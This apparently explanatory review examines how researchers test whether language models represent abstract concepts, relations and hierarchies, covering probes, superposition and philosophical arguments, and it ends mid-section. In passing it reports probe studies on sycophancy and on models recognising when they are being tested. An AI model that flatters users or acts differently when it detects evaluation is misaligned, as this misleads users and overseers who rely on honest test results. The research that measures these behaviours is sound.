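# Do large language models form internal representations of higher-order concepts, and what evidence would settle it?

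## Background: activations, concepts and what "higher-order" means

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Training sets the numbers, and engineers do not write grammar or facts about the world into the program. Nobody can tell by looking at the numbers what the network has learned to compute. It may contain internal states that stand for abstract ideas, relations and hierarchies of concepts, or only very detailed statistics about which words follow which. Which of these is true is disputed in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks.

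### From text to predictions

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A long word such as "grandmother" may become two or three tokens. The program then looks up each token's vector, a list of usually a few thousand numbers, in a table. At this stage, "bank" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in a text about loans.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models researchers study. Each layer adds to every token's vector in two steps. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes both in detail. The first step, attention, moves information between tokens. The network computes three further vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The better the query of "bank" matches the key of an earlier token such as "mud"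 or "fish", the more of that token's value the network adds to the vector for "bank". The second step, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, works on each token's vector separately. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" differs between the two texts.

The vector at a given layer is an activation, and most experiments in this field measure activations. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text, and researchers often use it to represent the sentence. After the final layer, the network turns that vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

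The adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random. Training runs text through the network and compares the probabilities at each position with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token, so it is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, 0.69 for 0.5, and 0 for 1. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates which small change in each weight would lower the penalty, makes those changes, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

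Nothing in this procedure specifies concepts, but there is reason to expect a network to form them because they would help it predict text. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, which texts may name, describe as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or mention in any of a hundred languages. Similar text can follow in each case, so a network that maps all these descriptions to one internal state can apply what it learned from one to the others. This shows that training rewards such a state, but not that training finds it.

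### A concept as a direction

Most work in the field starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a property corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the more strongly a text has the property, the further its activation lies along that direction. The idea is older than large language models. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) cites the standard example from early word vectors, where the step from "women" to "men" is roughly the same as the step from "queen" to "king", so one direction seems to represent gender.

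An example with two dimensions instead of thousands shows how this works. It uses the properties "cat" and "happy" from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026). Suppose that a text about a cat adds the vector (1, 0) to the activation and that a happy tone adds (0.6, 0.8). A cheerful story about a cat then has the activation (1.6, 0.8). To read a property back, we take the dot product of the activation and a reading vector by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If the reading vector for "cat" is (1, −0.75), the cheerful cat story correctly scores 1.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 1. A cheerful text about taxes, with the activation (0.6, 0.8), correctly scores 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

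The reading vector (1, −0.75) differs from the vector (1, 0) that the cat contributed. Reading along (1, 0) instead would have given the text about taxes a score of 0.6 for cats. Garg and colleagues therefore split the hypothesis into two claims, that the network adds properties up as vectors and that a dot product can recover them, and they prove that the second requires more than the first. In experiments, too, the vector that best detects a property may differ from the one that changes what the model writes when added to an activation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

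### More directions than dimensions

A plane has room for two perpendicular directions, and a layer with 4,000 numbers per token has room for 4,000. A model that covers chemistry, French verbs and the bridges of California would seem to need far more. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) put forward the usual explanation, superposition, in which directions overlap slightly instead of being exactly perpendicular, which makes room for more of them.

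Three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent three properties. The dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first property is present, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the correct values exactly. If two properties are present, each of them reads 1/2 instead of 1. If all three are present at full strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show the drawback of the arrangement. It works as long as few properties occur together, which is plausible for language, since a text about the Eiffel Tower seldom has much to do with quantum physics.

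Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains that for any fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Some popular figures overstate this number. Beckmann and Queloz quote an estimate that 100 dimensions easily hold 100,000 vectors at 88 to 92 degrees to one another, but the Welch bound, a classical inequality that Shi and colleagues reproduce, implies that at least one pair among so many vectors is 5.7 degrees or more off the perpendicular. At 4,096 dimensions, a common width for mid-sized models, the bound falls to 0.9 degrees, so it no longer rules out such an arrangement in networks of realistic size.

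The number of dimensions a layer needs depends more on how many properties occur at once than on how many there are in total. Suppose a layer must store m properties, of which at most k are present in any one text. Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough if every property must be readable by dot product, and that this is close to the minimum. If more complicated reading methods are allowed, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. Doubling k therefore roughly quadruples the number of dimensions needed in the first case but only about doubles it in the second.

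Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks and wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from these to real ones. If large models do work this way, finding concepts in them is difficult for two reasons. First, researchers have to estimate the directions, either from labelled examples or with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. Second, a failed search proves little, because a simple classifier can miss a concept that is present. Shi and colleagues work out a case in which two rare properties share a single dimension, where one raises the value and the other lowers it. The best linear readout misses half the variance of each property, however rare the two become, while a readout with a threshold comes close to perfect.

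### Three senses of "higher-order"

People who ask whether models represent "higher-order" concepts may have abstraction, relations or hierarchy in mind. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

A concept is abstract if it stays the same when the wording and format change. Bau Lab's course notes, *Are Concepts Different from Words?*, define concepts as what survives translation or rephrasing. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, built test items on the same idea, including one for the inference modus ponens. The English version is "If it rains, the ground is wet; it rains; so the ground is wet", the French version begins "S'il pleut alors le sol est mouillé", and the symbolic version is P → Q, P ⊢ Q. The three share almost no tokens. If their activations have something in common that the activations for other inferences lack, that shared part represents the inference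 rather than its wording. But the symbolic version also leaves out the rain, so it has less in common with the two sentences than they have with each other. Arithmetic allows a cleaner comparison because the value stays fixed, and *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports similar activations for "five plus three" in words and in numerals. Activations are still not fully abstract. Yuan and Su found that an item's format affected the overall pattern of similarity far more than its inference did.

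A relation is how things stand to one another, regardless of what they are. If Alice's daughter is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol, then Alice is Carol's grandmother. The two premises don't contain the word "grandmother", and you couldn't learn that Alice is Carol's grandmother by looking at Alice alone. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) gave models problems of this kind and then replaced the names with random three-letter strings, which have no family associations the models could use. The larger models still answered reliably.

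Hierarchy means that concepts contain other concepts. A dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, so a dog is an animal, and whatever is true of all animals is true of dogs. *ExpertLens* (2025) takes the dog example from the psychology of categories, where "animal" is the superordinate concept and "dog" the subordinate one. Representing a hierarchy takes more than getting single links right. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) read class membership off the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. For "dolphin" they correctly got cetaceans, but one level further up they got fish.

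A tree-like arrangement of vectors can also arise from simple word statistics. Words close together in a taxonomy tend to occur close together in text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, showed mathematically that this tendency makes word vectors computed only from co-occurrence counts separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish. They found the same pattern in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. A tree-like arrangement is therefore weak evidence that a model has a special mechanism for the relation "is a".

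"Higher-order" has two other uses that are irrelevant to this debate. Higher-order logic is a family of formal systems that quantify over properties as well as objects. Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind also represents that state. Finding that a model represents "grandmother of" would not show whether it uses higher-order logic or represents its own states.

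### What correct answers leave open

Marking a model's answers to questions is not enough to show how it produced them, because very different inner workings can produce the same answers. For example, one program might add one-digit numbers by looking them up in a table of all 100 sums, while another adds by rule. Both get every one-digit sum right, so only a question outside the table, such as 12 + 9, can distinguish them. A language model's training text is so large that a tester rarely knows which answers the model could have memorized.

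Something similar happens inside real networks. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, then, much later, abruptly starts getting the new ones right. It scores well on the training examples in both phases.

New questions reveal the difference in that case, but they don't always. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a small network that draws a skull by computing a colour for each pixel position. Every pixel is correct, so there are no new questions left to test it with. Yet the network builds the two halves of the symmetrical face along separate, tangled pathways, with no single component for the symmetry. The paper leaves open whether large language models are similar to this network. Activations can also contain information that a model's answers leave out. The Bau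 Lab notes cite research on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose activations carry information on sensitive topics that the models refuse to state.

So we need to ask three separate questions, which can be illustrated with an unfinished sentence that Levine uses, "The keys on the table". The first is whether a concept is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can detect from the activation at "table" that the subject is plural. The second is whether the model uses the concept, which an experimenter can test by changing the activation along the plural direction and checking whether the probability of "are" changes relative to that of "is". The third is whether the model applies the concept correctly, which means continuing this sentence and unfamiliar ones like it with "are", even though the nearest noun is singular.

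Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. Sakata and colleagues scored the first two separately. In Qwen3 14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a dot product picked the right parent class for living things in 80% of cases, but exchanging one class direction for another moved the model's prediction to the new class in only 12%. The 80% does not prove that the model uses the information. The 12% does not prove that the model ignores it, since the figure may be low partly because the experimenters pushed along the wrong direction. A model can also use a representation that is incorrectly applied. If the activation at "table" wrongly represents the subject as singular, the model may rely on that state completely and write "is".

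## What would count as having a concept: arguments and criteria

Experiments cannot yet answer these three questions because researchers disagree on what would count as an answer. Some argue that a program that learns from text alone cannot grasp meaning, whatever its activations look like. Others reply that the training task rules out very little about what the program can learn.

### The argument from form

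The best-known argument against attributing concepts to language models comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They use "form" for the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between form and something outside language. They define this relation as a set of pairs, each consisting of an expression and what a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding "Open the window!" means getting from those words to what the speaker is using them to communicate. Text contains only the expressions, so a system that learns only from text cannot learn the relation, however much text it has.

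Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with two English speakers on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and takes one speaker's place. It can manage small talk, and when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply used to follow similar messages. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

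When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the debate, that leading models now reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. That does not refute Bender and Koller, who argue only that a system trained on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Chatbots are also trained on people's ratings of their answers, so they no longer learn from form alone.

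The argument's premise that text contains nothing of i is easier to challenge. Bender and Koller also give the example of a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then has to run a program. They say code does not include what happens when it runs. They concede that some code does, because programmers write unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input. They reply that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise such tests, but it is hard to see why. A line stating that add(2, 3) should equal 5 is text like any other, and a model is penalised less in training if it predicts the "5". Recipes and accident reports also record causes and effects in the world.

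Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves most of the question about higher-order concepts open. Bender and Koller accept that networks learn word classes, similarity of meaning and some facts about subject-verb agreement from form. Their argument is compatible with a network having an internal state that stands for "plural" or "is a kind of". The experiments they cite are more relevant. In one, by Niven and Kao, Google's early model BERT did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension, but fell to chance once the experimenters added negated versions of the items so that single words no longer revealed the answer. BERT had relied on surface cues in that test, but this is little evidence about other tests or later models.

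### Five positions on meaning

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, divides meaning into two parts. Inferential semantics is how expressions bear on one another, for instance that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics is how words connect to things. He finds five positions in the literature:

1. Models have neither kind. Søgaard places Bender and Koller here, along with the philosopher John Searle.
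2. Models have inferential semantics only.
3. Models have both, because the arrangement of their internal states mirrors the arrangement of things in the world.
4. Models have both, because their words inherit reference from the people who wrote the training text, much as you can refer to Aristotle without knowing who named him.
5. All models have inferential semantics, but only chatbots have reference, which they get from training on human feedback.

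Søgaard combines the third and fourth. For higher-order concepts, the dispute between the first two matters most, because relations and hierarchies belong to the inferential part. The fourth could be true regardless of a model's activations.

To decide between the first two, Søgaard proposes asking whether the model has a world model, by which he means something that could be drawn as a graph of concepts, covers a good share of everyday ones, and has at least some recognisable relations, such as "is a". He believes that language models pass. He argues that anyone who denies this must say the models memorised every inference, and they are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text. Size is a good argument against memorisation, but thousands of rough rules of thumb also take up less room than the text they summarise, and a network might predict well from those without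 anything like a graph of concepts. The test is also lenient. Søgaard counts WordNet, a database of word relations, as a world model, so a language model could pass without using its graph for anything.

Søgaard bases his argument for reference on the finding that researchers can build bilingual dictionaries without any translated text, by matching the overall shape of one language's word vectors to that of another's. This works because "dog" is related to "cat" and "bone" in English vectors roughly as "Hund" is to "Katze" and "Knochen" in German ones. Søgaard says this would be impossible if models learned only syntax or inferential relations. Bender and Koller considered the similar case of translation systems that learn from separate texts in each language, and drew the opposite conclusion. They wrote that if such systems became accurate, that would show that translation does not require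 understanding. The two sides agree on the data but disagree about whether matching one language to another counts as referring to things in the world. Søgaard calls it only "weak" reference. For higher-order concepts, the useful finding is that two languages leave similar patterns of relations in text and that models learn these patterns in training.

### What the training task leaves open

Systems with the same goal can work in different ways, as with the two adding programs, one of which used a table and the other a rule. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that a model trained to predict the next word does nothing else, and so cannot reason. This argument confuses the goal of training with a description of the result, and it ignores the further training that chatbots get.

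This defeats an argument against concepts but doesn't give one in favour. The argument in favour is that a network predicts text better if it treats all descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge alike. Beckmann and Queloz point out that this argument has a limit, because a network learns to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if the difference helps it predict text. So we should expect concepts where they help prediction, and they need not match human ones. The argument also can't rule out that the network relies on surface cues, because a cue and a concept that lead to the same predictions incur the same penalty in training.

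In the cruder version of the sceptical argument, a language model is like "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table. Millière and Buckner answer that models write text that is not in their training data and have limited room for memorising. In the subtler version, models fill in between examples they have seen and fail when a task is far from all of them. On some tasks, a small change of phrasing makes performance collapse, which supports this view. But people also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question, so a failure doesn't prove that a concept is missing. Millière and Buckner therefore want carefully controlled tests of behaviour together with experiments on a model's internal states.

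### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of how things connect and distinguish three tiers in language models. A model has conceptual understanding when it has an internal state, called a feature, that links many descriptions of one entity or property. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of facts that change. It has principled understanding when it replaces many stored facts with a compact mechanism that produces them, as happens in grokking.

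The earlier family example can illustrate all three tiers. A state that responds the same way to "grandmother", "nan" and "grand-mère" would belong to the first tier. A link that records Alice as Carol's grandmother would belong to the second. The third would require a mechanism that derives "grandmother" from any two mother-daughter links, whoever the people are.

For the second tier, Beckmann and Queloz explain how a network could store a fact. The multi-layer perceptron at each layer can turn one direction into a sum of others. Given the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, it might add 0.9 times the direction for San Francisco, 1.0 times the one for "completed in 1937" and 0.8 times the one for "designed by Joseph Strauss". These numbers are made up, but Beckmann and Queloz cite experimental evidence that much of the recall of facts happens in the multi-layer perceptrons.

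The scheme's main advantage is that it allows one model to have mechanisms at several levels. A model may answer one question from a memorised phrase and another by applying a rule, so it makes more sense to ask about a particular task than about language models in general. However, what counts as "understanding" depends largely on how the scheme defines it. A spam filter that treats forty spellings of "Viagra" alike also links many forms of one thing, but few people would say it understands anything.

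Beckmann and Queloz recognise that any system that compresses its data well will have internal states that correlate with things in the world, so they also require that a state cause the behaviour it is supposed to explain. As evidence, they cite an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that later layers respond to the feature, but it is less clear whether they rely on it at normal strength, in an ordinary text about San Francisco.

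### Information, use and error

Philosophers of cognitive science have studied representation, a narrower notion than understanding. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that explains representation in terms of information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. Carrying information is not enough for representation, because nearly everything carries information about something. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. We say that the map represents the streets rather than the ink because its owner uses it to find the streets.

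In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes that an activation pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can, at least in principle, be wrong. The paper also proposes a test for each criterion.

The test for information uses a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. Let Z be whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and let h be the activation. The information that h carries about Z is

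I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. The probe's expected penalty can't be lower than H(Z | h). So if a probe always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, its penalty is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, and the activations carry at least 0.85 bits about number. Passing this test is easy. The words of the sentence carry the same information, and a powerful enough classifier could work out the answer from them without any help from the model.

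An experimenter can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it from the activation, leaving everything else in place, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about number changes this to 50% each, the model was using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99%, the output may be worse, but the change is in tense rather than number.

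Nobody knows how a model's later layers extract information about a property from an activation, so Harding requires an intervention to remove that information for every probe that could plausibly model how they do it, starting with small linear ones. If the intervention misses one method of extraction, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property. The intervention may also damage other information, such as information about sentence structure, and the experimenter may mistake the effect of that damage for evidence that the model uses the property. No experiment can check every probe and every other property, and Harding treats the test as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees. Harding adds that if two properties occur together throughout the training data, there may be no fact about which of them a state represents. The same problem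 arises when one of the properties is a surface cue.

The test for error works in the opposite direction. Suppose BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that an internal state marks "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher pushes that state towards "noun" without changing anything else. If BERT now accepts the sentence, the state was wrong and caused the mistake. If the state already marked the word as a noun, the mistake arose somewhere else, perhaps in how later layers used the state. The test helps researchers study how models apply concepts, because a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacks a concept or has misused it.

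Millière and Buckner warn that the test needs a prior account of what the state is for. They use the old example of a nerve cell in a frog that fires at flies and occasionally at bees. Firing at a bee is an error if the cell represents "fly", but correct if it represents "fly or bee". Many theories decide between these by the cell's function, meaning what evolution or learning selected it to do. Training a model to predict text plausibly selects states that track grammar, but whether it also selects states that track the world is disputed. Mollo and Millière argue that further training on human ratings does, because raters prefer true answers. Søgaard objects that this further training might leave an already optimal model unchanged. There would then be two identical models, only one of which could refer to anything, and no experiment on activations could tell them apart.

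Yetman gives a different reason for attributing representations, which is that they explain robust behaviour. For example, a squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points and around many obstacles. Explaining this by muscles and nerves would require a different account for each route, whereas saying that the squirrel represents where the feeder is covers them all. On this view, a state represents a property if it carries information the system can exploit, if exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to that property, and if the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. The behaviour need not succeed. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will get lost every time, but the map still represents the city.

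This is a good standard for when the word "representation" is worth using. Yetman argues by elimination that language models meet it. If memorisation and table look-up can't explain some key cases, representation is the only plausible explanation left. That holds only if there is no third option, and the rules of thumb that were a problem for Søgaard's argument may be one. Yetman also leaves open whether such representations amount to concepts.

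Yetman and Harding disagree about generality. On Harding's account, a state represents a property relative to a task, and Yetman thinks this makes representations explain too little. Yetman's worry is serious for abstract concepts, which are supposed to stay the same when wording and format change. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes a similar demand in its criteria for beliefs, requiring that the same decoding method work across different subjects. That can be hard to achieve. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones, and found that they did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had apparently picked up something like "simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia" instead of truth.

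### Four hypotheses about one concept

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that a representation forms from the claim that the model uses it. It also notes that results can depend on the model, layer, property and dataset, so it is best to ask about one concept in one model at a time. When a probe seems to find a concept, such as "grandmother of", there are four main possibilities.

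A model's activations may encode only a surface cue. If the grandmother problems in a test name three people and the mother problems name two, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the number of names. Or the activations may encode the grandmother relation without later layers using it. The model may also use the relation in only some tasks, such as answering "Who is Carol's grandmother?" but not working out who is oldest. Finally, one representation may serve every task that involves grandmothers.

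| Hypothesis | Probe with controls for cues | Transfer to new wording | Intervention on the state | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cue only | Falls to guessing once the cue no longer predicts the concept | Fails where the cue is missing and errs where it misleads | Any effect follows the cue, not the concept | Correct only where cue and concept agree |
| Encoded but unused | Succeeds | The same probe still works | No more effect than a random change of equal size | No prediction, since any success comes by another route |
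| Used in some tasks only | Succeeds, perhaps with a different probe for each task | Works within a task but may fail between tasks | Expected change in some tasks and none in others | Correct in some tasks, unreliable in others |
| One general representation | Succeeds with one probe for all tasks | Works across wordings, formats and tasks | The same change has the expected effect in every task | Mostly correct, and correcting the state repairs many of the errors |

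Controls and new wording distinguish a surface cue from the other three hypotheses. Researchers need an intervention to tell whether the model uses what it encodes, and several different tasks to tell whether that use is general. Even a clean result on one task fits both of the last two hypotheses.

Some results are less informative than the table suggests. If an intervention has no effect, the experimenter may only have chosen the wrong direction. A model that answers unfamiliar questions well may contain the representation but reach its answers without using it. Different hypotheses can also be true of different parts of one model. For instance, early layers might encode only the number of names, and later layers the relation.

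Uneven performance is especially easy to misread. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms (arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C") that works on any topic. Knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override this mechanism when a valid conclusion sounds false. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the model can reason about some topics and not others. Testing whether the general mechanism was still running when the model answered wrongly would require examining its internal states on those questions.

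## Reading concepts from activations: probes and similarity

The usual way to find out whether a concept is decodable is to train a probe, the simple classifier from Harding's test for information. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish possible events from impossible ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect texts and label them, for example 1 for "Someone cooled a drink with ice" and 0 for "Someone cooled a drink with fire".
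2. Run each text through the model without changing its weights, and record the activation at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Set some texts aside, and fit a classifier to the activations and labels of the others.
4. Let the classifier label the texts set aside, and count how often it is right.

The classifier is usually logistic regression, which turns an activation h into a probability:

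P(possible | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))).

Here w is a direction, like the reading vector that detected cats in the earlier example, and b is a single number. Fitting means finding the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability. The probe gives "possible" a probability of 50% if w · h + b is 0, and 88% if it is 2. Researchers fit a separate probe for each layer and report either accuracy or AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive text above a random negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

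In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) used linear probes to look for the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort questions from "Remember" to "Create". The dataset had 1,128 questions, 188 per level, so guessing would score 16.7%. The probes passed 90% accuracy by the second layer of a Qwen model and the eleventh of a Gemma model. Most mistakes were between neighbouring levels, which the researchers take as a sign that the models represent the order of the levels. But the probes also confused "Apply" with "Create", which are three levels apart. The researchers suspect this is because both kinds of question are often commands, which would mean the probes were responding at least partly to wording.

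### When the probe does the work

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself, with little help from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, or labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition every time. Because the tags are random, a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

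In an invented example, a researcher trains two probes to separate words for living things from other words, and assigns the control labels by tossing a coin for each word. A linear probe scores 90% on the real task and 62% on the control task, so its selectivity is 28 points. A probe with a hidden layer scores 93% and 89%, so its selectivity is 4 points. If 80% of the test words also occurred in training, a perfect memoriser would get those right on the control task and guess half of the rest correctly, for a total of 90%. The second probe's control score of 89% is close to that, so it could have reached most of its 93% on the real task by memorising words. The linear probe's result is therefore better evidence about the model, despite its lower accuracy.

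Hewitt and Liang found much the same with ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Dropout, a common technique for discouraging memorisation, did not reliably raise selectivity, the gap between the two scores. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second were 5.4 points more selective, perhaps because a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer.

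*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove ambiguity. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise needs more bits, so the measure penalises memorisation without a separate control task.

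A control task is also useless if a probe can't succeed at it by memorising. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trains probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final multiple-choice answer. A probe with its own attention step was right 87.98% of the time, against 31.85% for a linear probe. When trained on random labels, the attention probe did no better than chance, and the paper concludes that the probe normally reads out information instead of working out the answers itself. But memorising random labels for one set of questions doesn't help predict the labels for others, so even a probe powerful enough to work out the answers would have failed. Hewitt and Liang's control task avoids this problem because its test reuses words from training.

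*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. This is true only in the weak sense that something in the activations predicts the labels, and that something may be a surface cue.

### When the wording gives the answer away

The simplest check for surface cues is to train a second classifier on the text alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual version. It turns each text into a list of word counts, gives less weight to words that occur in most texts, and fits a logistic regression to these lists, just as the probe fits one to activations. The study also tried using only text length or short strings of characters. The character strings detected unsafe prompts better than words did.

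*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this into a rule. A probe counts as evidence about a model's internals only to the extent that it outscores the strongest baseline, including one that always gives the most common label. That margin can be small even when the probe scores well. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In a Gemma model, a classifier that saw only the words of the responses came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe. In a Llama model, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08.

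A harder test uses texts with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to predict which capabilities a query requires, along three axes. On 220 queries with misleading cues, the probes got all three axes right 60.45% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for three text-only classifiers. This is good evidence that the model computes something those classifiers miss, though it might still be a subtler cue in the text.

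Testing an untrained copy of a network shows how much of a score comes from the architecture rather than from training. Random layers scramble their input but don't erase it, so texts with similar words still get similar activations. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for meaningful dimensions scored 0.60 to 0.68 in three language models with random weights, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained versions. Training doesn't always raise the score this much. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested a network that designs molecules, and a probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. Only the trained network can design good molecules, so it must have learned something that these probes could not detect. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "decodable" information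 from "emergent" information, which a trained network must carry to a greater degree than an untrained network with the same architecture.

The last remedy is to test the probe on a format absent from its training data. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for the claim that models internally recognise when someone is testing them. The usual probes are trained to distinguish exam-style test questions from casual chats. Devbunova found that such a probe had learned to detect exam format. It flagged as tests 98.8% of the exam-style test questions and 94.5% of ordinary user requests that Devbunova had rewritten in exam format, but none of the test prompts written as conversation.

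Devbunova then trained a probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats. It wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly flagged all the conversational test prompts. So the activations contain information besides format that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. But the probe was trained on all four combinations, and the test prompts still came from different datasets than the user requests, so it might be detecting topics or some other feature of those datasets.

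### Possible, improbable, impossible

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a more clearly abstract concept, whether an event could happen. They sorted events into four categories. Cooling a drink with ice is probable, cooling it with snow is improbable, and cooling it with fire is impossible. Cooling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because it makes no sense in any world.

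They used difference vectors instead of logistic regression. To separate improbable from impossible events, they took pairs of sentences that differed only in category, subtracted one activation from the other at the final full stop, and averaged the differences. For a new pair, they calculated the dot product of each activation with this average and checked whether the higher score went to the sentence from the correct category. Guessing gets half the pairs right. The method has no hidden layer and few choices beyond which layer to use, so it has little capacity to memorise examples.

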